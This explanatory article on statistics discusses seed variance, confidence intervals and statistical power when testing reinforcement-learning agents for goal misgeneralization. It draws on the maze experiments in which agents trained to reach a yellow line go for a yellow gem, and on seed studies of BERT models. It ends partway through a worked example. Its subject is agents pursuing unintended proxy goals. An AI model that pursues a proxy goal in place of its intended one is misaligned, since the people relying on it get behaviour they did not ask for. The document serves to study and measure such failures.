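# Seed variance and statistical power when comparing an agent's behavior across test conditions

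## What is compared when an agent is tested under altered conditions?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. Two different goals can earn the same reward throughout training, in which case researchers can't tell from a high training score which goal the program will pursue in a new environment. To find out, they alter one feature of the test environment, such as the color or position of an object, and compare what the program does. Chance affects this comparison at several points, including training, because the same code started from a different random number can produce a program that behaves differently in the altered test. Seed variance is the spread in behavior between such training runs. Statistical power is the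 probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size when the difference is real.

### Agents, levels and seeds

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a program, called the agent, that interacts with an external environment. At each step, the agent's policy maps its current internal state to an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and researchers usually test it after training, with its weights fixed.

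Many such tests use Procgen, a benchmark of 16 game-like environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm generates each instance of a game, called a level, and varies the layout and the appearance and position of objects. In Procgen's maze game, the walls, the position of the goal object, the background texture and the size of the maze (from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares) all change from level to level. An episode is one attempt at one level. In the version of the maze discussed below, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal object and receives a reward of 10, or after 500 steps if it hasn't reached the object.

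A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. In the small grid world studied in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the training seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the training levels, and the actions the agent samples while it learns. Running the same seed again reproduced the trained weights bit for bit. Levels also have seeds, which are often confused with training seeds. A new level seed puts the same agent into a new maze, whereas a new training seed produces a new agent. The same agent may also finish the same level differently on a second attempt, because many policies assign a probability to each move and draw the move at random, and this variation is called evaluation noise.

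### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then tested it in mazes that held a yellow star and a red gem. In the 2022 version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line, placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes where a red line and a yellow gem replaced the yellow line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes.

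"Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned exactly the same reward in training, but they lead to different places in the altered test. If the designer wanted a line-seeking agent, "go to the yellow thing" is a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. Koch and colleagues define it in terms of reward functions. An agent trained on a reward function *R* scores poorly on *R* in the altered environment, yet it still acts capably and appears to optimize some other function *R′*. An agent that only blunders into walls has suffered a capability failure instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses essentially the same definition of goal misgeneralization.

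Koch and colleagues name some preconditions for the failure. Training has to be varied enough to produce skills that carry over, and a proxy has to track the reward during training but diverge from it in the test. These conditions don't guarantee the failure. Which goal an agent learns depends on the system's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and training algorithm to favor some solutions over others. Since the training reward is the same for pursuing color or shape, something else must determine which one the agent pursues, and chance events in a particular training run are an obvious candidate.

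Koch and colleagues adopt what philosophers call the intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the network explicitly represents yellowness or anything else. The claim "this agent's goal is the yellow object" is therefore a prediction about how the agent will behave in further mazes, and researchers can check it by counting how often it holds.

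Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image, shrunk from 512 × 512. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent that cannot see the red line is not really choosing color over shape when it walks to the gem, so the 89% is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than it looks.

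### Preference and capability

Researchers need two numbers for each agent. The preference score is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches a given candidate goal object first. The capability score measures whether the agent still acts competently in the test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by mean episode length when they repeated the experiment with 100 agents in a simplified 5 × 5 maze. Their trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moved at random took 96.

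The preference score is ambiguous without the capability score. A randomly moving agent usually reaches one of the two objects by chance within its 500 steps, so it still gets a preference score, which will be near 50% if the objects are similarly placed. A skilled agent that goes to either object equally often also scores 50%, and only the episode lengths distinguish the two agents. The capability score is also ambiguous on its own, because two agents that both finish in 4 steps may be heading for opposite objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they care most about this case, where preferences differ and capabilities stay intact.

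Both scores need careful interpretation. A skilled agent heading for one object may step on the other by chance. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a yellow line and an invisible object in the same maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object in roughly 20% of episodes, so they treat 80% as a full preference. They measured this baseline in small mazes without dead ends, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in the original mazes, so comparing the 89% with it would be a mistake. Long episodes can also skew the mean episode length. An agent that solves most levels immediately but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this in practice.

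Brown and Young include a capability check in their count. For each pair of objects, they run 100 episodes in 8 × 8 mazes and record how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. Suppose the counts are 60, 20 and 20. The preference score for the first object is 60%, but its share of the episodes in which the agent reached an object is 75%. Either figure can be useful if the researcher states the denominator. The choice matters in practice, since Koch and colleagues mention that the agent in their 2021 experiment occasionally got stuck in a corner.

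A researcher can compare these scores in two ways. In the gem test both objects are present at once, so the natural comparison is with the 50% that an indifferent agent would score. Other experiments compare an agent's scores under two test conditions, which are versions of the test environment that differ in one deliberately set feature. For example, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, another Procgen game, on levels where a coin always lay at the far right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The relevant measure is the drop in the share of episodes in which the agent collects the coin when the coin is moved.

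### How precise is a score?

Imagine five agents, trained with five different seeds, whose preference scores for the gem are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.70. The standard deviation expresses how far individual agents typically lie from that mean. To get it, one squares the five distances from the mean, adds them up (0.16), divides by one less than the number of agents (0.04) and takes the square root, which gives 0.20. The standard error expresses something else, namely how far the mean itself would typically land from its true value if someone trained five agents afresh. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of agents:

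$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.09$$

Training more agents shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation, because the agents still differ as much as they did before. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of blood sugar in 36 people, with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL and a standard error of 5 mg/dL. He complains that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable.

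A 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by a multiple of the standard error, about 2 in large samples. With five agents the multiple is 2.78, because five values give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and the interval for the mean runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many studies if every assumption behind the calculation held, not the probability that this particular interval does. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies and finds such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

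The interval also doesn't show where a single agent will fall. One of the five imaginary agents, at 0.4, lies outside it. Patterson and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* about real agents, whose behavior can differ greatly between seeds. They suggest describing the agents themselves with the standard deviation or a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of individual agents.

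For the yellow gem the raw data are yes-or-no outcomes, and the standard error follows from the share itself:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{102}} \approx 0.031$$

Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives an interval of 83% to 95%. This method becomes unreliable when a share is close to 0 or 100%. Wilson's formula, which allows the interval to extend further on one side, gives about 81% to 94%.

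This interval is respectable, but it covers new episodes, not new training runs. If a single agent produced all 102 episodes, as the wording "the agent" suggests, the interval describes what that agent would do in more mazes of the same kind. An agent trained from another seed might take the gem 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, and the 102 episodes are not evidence against any of these rates. The interval therefore supports an agent-level claim, meaning a claim about one trained agent. To make a procedure-level claim, about the agents this training procedure tends to produce, researchers need a sample of agents and should count agents rather than episodes.

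Langosco and colleagues report in the 2022 version that the result held across multiple random seeds, but they don't say how many. Readers can't tell whether the number was closer to three or thirty, which would support very different conclusions. Long training times partly explain why researchers in this area report so little about seeds. Each of these training runs took about 30 hours on a data-center graphics processor, so training thirty agents would have taken about 900 hours.

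### False alarms, misses and power

Suppose the mean preference score is 0.70 under one test condition and 0.50 under another. The effect size is the true difference between the two means, as defined in *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018). Some authors divide this difference by the standard deviation to get a unitless number, so with a standard deviation of 0.20, a difference of 0.20 becomes an effect size of 1.

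A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis and all the other assumptions were correct. Researchers declare a difference when the p-value falls below the significance level, a threshold set in advance, usually at 0.05.

A false positive is a declared difference where none exists, and a threshold of 0.05 allows one in about 5% of the tests in which the null hypothesis is true. For example, Colas and colleagues compared two equally good algorithms on a simulated running task, with five seeds each, and obtained learning curves that seemed well apart and a p-value of 0.031.

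A false negative is the opposite error: the difference is real and the test fails to detect it. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative, and it always refers to some assumed effect size. Take a true difference of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.10 for the estimated difference. The test then needs an estimate of at least 1.96 × 0.10, or 0.196. Estimates scatter evenly around 0.20, so only slightly more than half of them will clear the bar, and the power is about 52%. With twice as many agents the standard error falls to 0.071 and the power rises to 81%. With four times as many it reaches 98%. (These figures rest on the normal curve and are somewhat too kind to very small samples.)

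Researchers often plan for a power of 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two teams study the same real effect, each with 80% power, the chance that both find it is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In 32% of cases, one team reports a significant difference and the other does not, and readers may well mistake this for a contradiction even though both teams measured the same thing.

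## How far can the training seed alone change the goal an agent seems to pursue?

Researchers need many agents to describe a training procedure only if agents from different seeds behave differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked for such differences with the yellow line and the yellow gem. They trained more than 1,000 agents, varying only the seed within each batch, and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

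### What a new seed changes

The seed in their experiments determines both the agent's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Small differences of this kind can grow during reinforcement learning. Unlike image classifiers, which train on the same pictures in every run, two agents with different initial weights make different first moves and so collect different experience. The training algorithm then adjusts each agent's network to its own experience.

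The seed may also control less than its user expects. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different total, and after millions of updates the two networks may differ noticeably. Exact repetition can therefore require software settings that force a fixed order, as well as a fixed seed. Outside services can also introduce variation that the seed doesn't control. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model tries to reconstruct the strategy of a game-playing program, sent no seed to the service that ran the language model, so the model's output could vary even when the benchmark's own seed stayed the same.

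This uncontrolled randomness does not distort an estimate of the spread between training runs, because it is part of that spread. However, it can prevent researchers from reproducing a particular unusual agent, even if they retrain with the published seed.

### One hundred agents in a smaller maze

The original maze was poorly suited to studying seeds. Shrinking the image often hid the line, the line and the gem were slightly different yellows, and a training run took Ramanauskas and Şimşek about 40 hours on a graphics processor. For the simplified 5 × 5 maze, they redrew both objects in pure colors and removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also ended each test episode when the agent reached either object. A run in this maze took about 40 minutes, so 100 runs would take under 70 hours of computing instead of 4,000.

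One hundred agents each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line, and all were then tested on the same 1,000 held-out levels. Because the levels were the same, no agent could score higher by drawing a more favorable set of mazes. Accidental contact alone gives a score of 20%, so a score near 20% for one object amounts to a full preference for the other.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several showed no preference but reached an object just as quickly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same 100 agents again. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. For example, the agents from seeds 3016 and 3472 were both fully capable, but the first went for the green line and the second for the gem. When the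 line was blue, the agents again preferred the gem, and some became less capable.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, and the red-line results largely support this. But agents that had behaved alike in the red-line test behaved differently in the green-line test, without any retraining. A researcher who ran only the red-line test, even on 100 seeds, would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

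### Could the spread be evaluation noise?

Luck in the test episodes also makes scores differ, so it is worth checking how much of the spread it could produce. The standard error of a share is largest when the true share is one half. For 1,000 episodes it is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. If all 100 agents had the same true preference of 50%, nearly all of their scores would fall between 45% and 55%. Agents that score 80% and 50% are about 15 standard errors apart (the standard error of the difference is about 2 points). Evaluation noise can blur the scores slightly but cannot turn one population of identical agents into line-seekers and gem-seekers.

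With only ten episodes per agent, the standard error could reach 16 points, and a gap between scores of 80% and 50% could plausibly be due to chance. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports this kind of chance variation in real robot arms that learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards. Testing the same trained network twice changed the outcome in 40 of 120 object placements, and the two success counts differed by 2 out of 10 on average. For one of the four training methods, ACT, the differences between seeds were no larger than these chance differences. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started to move at all.

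### The color-channel explanation

The agents may have responded differently to a green line, but not to a red one, because they had learned to detect yellow in different ways. An agent receives its image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green without blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three earn the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that chance events in training determine which grid an agent relies on.

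An agent that relies on the red grid walks to a yellow gem rather than a green line, because the line hardly shows up in that grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects and goes to the line, presumably because the line has the familiar shape. An observer would say that the first agent's goal is a color and the second's is a shape, but the two may differ only in the grid they use.

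By the same reasoning, the red line should have split the agents too, since an agent that relies on the red grid can see it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures were the cause, because their colors are not evenly distributed over the three grids. They replaced the textures with plain black and trained 100 new agents. The results for the red and green lines were now much more similar. Given a choice between the two lines, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as would be expected if they used both grids. Still, the agents that preferred the red line lost some capability, unlike those that preferred the green line. The colors of the maze walls, or of the mouse that represents the agent, may be the reason.

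Because a red line on a black background is invisible in the green grid, the explanation predicts that agents that prefer the green line to the red line will also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to these two preference scores and got an R² of 0.56, so the first score accounts for 56% of the variance between agents in the second. This relationship is strong, but they had expected a stronger one. If the scores spread over tens of points, evaluation noise of at most 1.6 points can explain only a small part of the remaining 44%. Agent-8894, numbered by its seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have learned something about shape as well as color, with shape mattering more.

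The explanation fits another batch of 100 agents badly. These agents trained on a red line against black, which is visible in only one grid, so the seed could not affect which grid they used to find the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, they again divided roughly evenly, and the researchers write that they cannot explain this. Agents from this batch also chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of episodes, more than the baseline for a full preference. This suggests that they were avoiding the other colors, perhaps treating them as walls. Avoiding green could also have kept some of them from choosing the yellow line, though this is a guess. The color grids explain much of what happened with the yellow line, but the seed can evidently change other things that affect the choice.

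### Odd agents among 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and looked for unusual cases.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly capable. Agent-2505 was highly capable in every test and had no color preference. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 went to a yellow line as readily as to the white line they had trained on, as if the blue grid had no effect. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines in other tests, but it performed worse than a randomly moving agent when each line was pure red, green or blue.

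Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched for these cases after the fact, using clustering tools and simple sorting. With two scores for each of 11 tests, the search covered 512 × 22 = 11,264 numbers, and some of those will look odd by chance. Agent-6406, for example, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. All of these preferences were close to 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to chance. A strong preference like Agent-439's is too many standard errors from 50% to be explained that way, but one such agent in 512 gives only a rough idea of how often the procedure produces them.

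### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account of why retrained systems diverge. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on new data of the kind used in training. The usual test doesn't distinguish these predictors, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one the pipeline returns. The predictors may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

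D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the number of days D for which a person remains infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people *I* grows according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early case counts in an epidemic determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day (0.5 − 0.2), and so does a β of 0.4 with 10 infectious days (0.4 − 0.1). Both fit the early data equally well, but about 23% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the starting guess for D determined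 which solution they got, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude. A neural network's initial weights play the same role as that starting guess.

They contrast underspecification with a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one such conflict they cite, a skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the best predictor had to use it, and retraining would reproduce the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, retraining can produce a different defect, or none. Divergence between seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is only weak evidence against it, since the training algorithm may reach the same one of several equally good solutions every time.

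*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a condition under which reinforcement learning can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal. Suppose that an agent's return on each level is between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it accepts this agent whenever α is at most ε. In the yellow-line maze, α is zero because no training level contained a red line or a gem.

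The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model the inductive biases that would make this likely or unlikely. Measuring how often it happens requires retraining. In practice, though, even a few training levels that distinguish between the goals can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the resulting agents pursued it far more reliably in tests with randomly placed coins.

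### The same pattern in image and language models

Researchers had retrained image and language models many times before anyone did so with the maze agents. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed, and measured their accuracy on ordinary photographs and on distorted versions, including heavily pixelated ones.

The language experiments use BERT, a network trained first on a large amount of general text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of examples for a particular task (fine-tuning). In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small final classifier and in the order of the examples. The training data encouraged the shortcut of answering "yes"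 whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, so that the words matched but the second sentence did not follow from the first.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT with 25 different seeds. They tested how each model matched pronouns to occupations and computed a bias correlation, which is high when the model's gender associations follow US employment statistics. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 models, made by fine-tuning each of 5 pretrained BERTs 20 times.

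| Study | Training runs | Measure that hardly varied | Measure that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, images | 50 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs: mean 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Accuracy on pixelated photographs: mean 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| D'Amour and colleagues, language | 5 pretrainings × 20 fine-tunings | Accuracy in resolving pronouns: 96.0–96.5% | Correlation with employment statistics: 0.26–0.51 |
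| McCoy and colleagues | 100 fine-tunings | Accuracy on sentences like those in training: 83.6–84.8% | Accuracy with subject and object swapped: 0–66% |
| Sellam and colleagues | 25 pretrainings | Accuracy in resolving pronouns: 62.6% ± 1.2 | Bias correlation: 0.1–0.7 |

McCoy and colleagues' result is perhaps the most striking, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, which left the seed little to change. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the scores mean that some models always applied the shortcut while others did somewhat better than chance. The models varied widely on only one of the six main categories of test sentences. On the other five they were reasonably consistent, much as the maze agents were with a red line.

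In an earlier experiment, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on a synthetic training set that two rules fitted equally well. In some types, every copy learned the same rule, while in others, individual copies strongly favored opposite rules. Seed variance thus depends on the network as well as the task, so a figure measured for one architecture may be wrong for another.

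The 100 BERT models may even fall into distinct kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that used the shortcut and those that generalized better lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights of one kind into those of the other requires passing through networks that perform worse. An average over both kinds might therefore not describe any actual model.

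Good scores on the ordinary test also don't identify the models with low gender correlation. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language models, the rank correlation between pronoun accuracy and gender correlation was only 0.08. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result from one model supports only a claim about that model, the equivalent of an agent-level claim. Sellam and colleagues also distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it.

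In another experiment, Sellam and colleagues gave each of the 25 models further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, and the mean bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. But individual models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so someone who compared one model before the training with one from a different seed after it could easily have found that the training increased the bias.

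Wide variation between models can arise by chance when the test groups are small. D'Amour and colleagues trained 10 classifiers of skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between the models within two skin types than it did overall. They shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups of patients would produce by chance. Chance variation as large as the observed variation was common for one of the two skin types (p = 0.29) and rarer for the other (p = 0.03).

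*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates real differences between training runs from test-set noise for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. More than 90% of the variance between runs therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. Test-set noise of about a point can explain most of a spread that small, but it matters little for maze agents whose scores differ by tens of points.

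### Newer reinforcement-learning studies

Recent studies of reinforcement learning tend to either train many seeds or test the agent's goal, and seldom do both. Brown and Young's study is of the second kind. They trained 298 agents, some to reach a single object and others to reach two different objects in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did, the reverse of the original gem result. One reason may be the size of the objects in the agent's image. Brown and Young's objects occupy 16 × 16 pixels, whereas an object in a large maze of the original experiment could shrink to one to four colored pixels, which leaves little shape to learn.

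Brown and Young trained each of these agents with a single seed. They acknowledge this as a limitation, but argue that the many combinations of colors and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages: if agents trained on crosses usually go for crosses, whatever the color, a few unlucky seeds won't have created the pattern. The argument is weaker for individual comparisons. For instance, they show that reversing the order of two training stages can change an agent's final preferences considerably, but with one agent for each order, part of such a change could be due to the seed. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Without repeated seeds, it is impossible to tell which of the model's errors a better theory could remove.

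Other studies use many seeds but measure performance rather than goals. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 seeds for each method. On a simulated gene-therapy task, one version of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, produced a dense cluster of agents with low returns and a wider spread of agents with higher returns. Sixteen of the 50 agents completed the required sequence of steps at most 15% of the time. This difference in capability isn't evidence of different goals, but it again shows how a mean over seeds can hide separate groups.

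The effect of an intervention can even change sign. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how strongly a model's behavior depends on what the researchers perturbed. Each value was statistically significant against controls from its own run. A researcher with only one of these runs would have found a significant effect without knowing that another seed might reverse it.

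Seeds do not always matter this much. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools, reports success rates of 44%, 42% and 43% on unfamiliar tasks for three seeds of one method. All three runs started from the same trained model, and the seed changed only the order of the tasks and the sampling of the model's attempts. That may be why the results were so similar, although McCoy and colleagues' models also shared nearly all of their starting weights and still diverged. The choice of measure probably matters more. A success rate is close to what the reward directly encourages, whereas nothing in the maze training favored choosing a green line over a yellow gem, or the reverse.

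Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the divergence itself. They measure it by comparing the probabilities that two independently trained agents assign to each action, averaged over the situations that such agents encounter. Their method builds on algorithms that reward an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. A setting called the temperature, α, controls the strength of this reward, and at a high temperature all agents stay close to uniformly random behavior and hence close to each other. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two agents' estimates of the future reward that follows each action *a* in a situation *s*. Hussing and colleagues prove that if both agents choose actions by the standard exponential rule at the same temperature, then

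$$\alpha(s) \ge \frac{\max_a |Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)|}{\kappa} \quad \text{implies} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le 2\kappa$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions and κ is the tolerance that the researcher chooses. The more the estimates disagree, the more randomness it takes to keep the behavior similar.

A single training run has no access to the estimates of other runs, so Hussing and colleagues train two estimating networks within each run and use their disagreement as a substitute. The temperature starts high and falls as the two networks converge. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half, though training needed somewhat more experience. The measure covers situations the agents meet in their training environment, so two agents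 could agree almost perfectly by this measure and still behave differently in a maze with a green line and a yellow gem.

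## Which observations count as independent?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered each of 100 agents a green line and a yellow gem on 1,000 levels, which produced 100,000 episodes. For a claim about one agent, such as the agent from seed 3472, the sample is that agent's 1,000 episodes. For a claim about the training procedure, the sample is the 100 agents, because training also involves chance and was run 100 times. The episodes only make the measurement of each agent more precise.

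Observations are independent when knowing how one deviates from the true average doesn't help predict how another deviates. For a procedure-level claim, episodes of one agent are not independent, because an agent that took the gem more often than average in its first 500 episodes will probably do so in the next 500. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, suggests looking for the step at which the researcher draws new experimental conditions. In its example, a simulated network handles a million data packets in one run. All the packets share one layout and one seed, so the researcher has observed one unit a million times.

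The independent unit is sometimes a participant, a household or a group of related prompts rather than a seed. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) makes claims about people, using models trained on records from individual participants and households, so it resamples participants or households to get its intervals. It also resamples its five seeds, since they are another source of chance, and treats agreement among them as a consistency check. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, one unit is a test prompt together with its paraphrases and every answer the model gave to them. One of its measurements has 670 rows but only 52 units.

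Training runs can also depend on one another. McCoy and colleagues' 100 language models, which shared one pretrained network, are 100 observations of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining. Researchers with only one run sometimes look for observations within it, for example by comparing documents that were in the training data with documents that were not, to see how much the model memorized. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that these documents may not be independent, because they all act on the same weights and training on one can change how the model handles another.

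### Words, lakes and beetles

Statisticians call a source of variation a factor, and distinguish fixed factors from random ones. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that participants in a psychology experiment are a random factor because the researcher regards them as a sample of the people who might have taken part. The experimental condition is a fixed factor because the conclusion is only about the conditions tested. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) similarly defines fixed effects as those that researchers can observe exhaustively. A training seed is a fixed factor when the claim is about one agent, but a random factor when the claim is about the training procedure.

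Psychologists had long treated participants as a random factor, but they often didn't treat the words they showed participants that way. Suppose participants respond faster to a list of verbs than to a list of nouns. If the researcher happened to choose easy verbs, nearly every participant will show the difference, and recruiting more participants will not reveal that the choice of verbs caused it. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount that Clark made this argument in 1973 and that his field then began to demand evidence that results held beyond the particular words used. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that nobody could list all possible words and sentences, so the materials in these experiments have to be a sample. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed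 that the problem persisted in experiments with photographs of people, and that failing to treat either participants or stimuli as a random factor can seriously bias the results.

In a test of trained agents, seeds correspond to the participants and levels to the words. Clark criticized researchers for ignoring variation among words, but researchers who test agents usually ignore variation among seeds. They use hundreds of levels because an algorithm can generate them with almost no effort, while each new agent takes hours to train. Brown and Young, for example, used a single seed per agent.

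Ecologists have the same difficulty. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term pseudoreplication for testing a treatment's effect as if repeated measurements were independent repetitions of the treatment. In one of his examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot at different rates at depths of 1 and 10 meters by sinking eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference would show that the two spots differ, but depth may not be the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

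Taking more measurements makes this error more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves naturally hold 52 and 50 beetles per square meter. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts beetles in sample squares in both halves. With 10 squares per half, the researcher wrongly finds an effect 9% of the time, with 30 squares 16% of the time, and with enough squares almost always. If the researcher instead assigns the herbicide at random to many small plots, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Two agents trained by the same procedure are like the two halves of the field. With enough episodes, their scores will differ significantly, and a researcher who changed an irrelevant detail between the two training runs could mistake the difference for an effect of that detail.

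Hurlbert objected to significance tests that made the conclusions of unreplicated experiments look more rigorous than they were. He did not object to the experiments themselves, since a whole lake, for example, is hard to replicate. Twenty years later, in a reply to a critic, he added that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

### Five agents and 5,000 episodes

Suppose five agents, tested for 1,000 episodes each, have preference scores for the gem of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The mean is 0.676. A researcher who pools all 5,000 episodes gets a standard error of

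$$\sqrt{\frac{0.676 \times 0.324}{5000}} \approx 0.0066$$

and reports 0.676 ± 0.013. This looks extremely precise, and it puts the mean 26 standard errors above the 50% of an indifferent agent.

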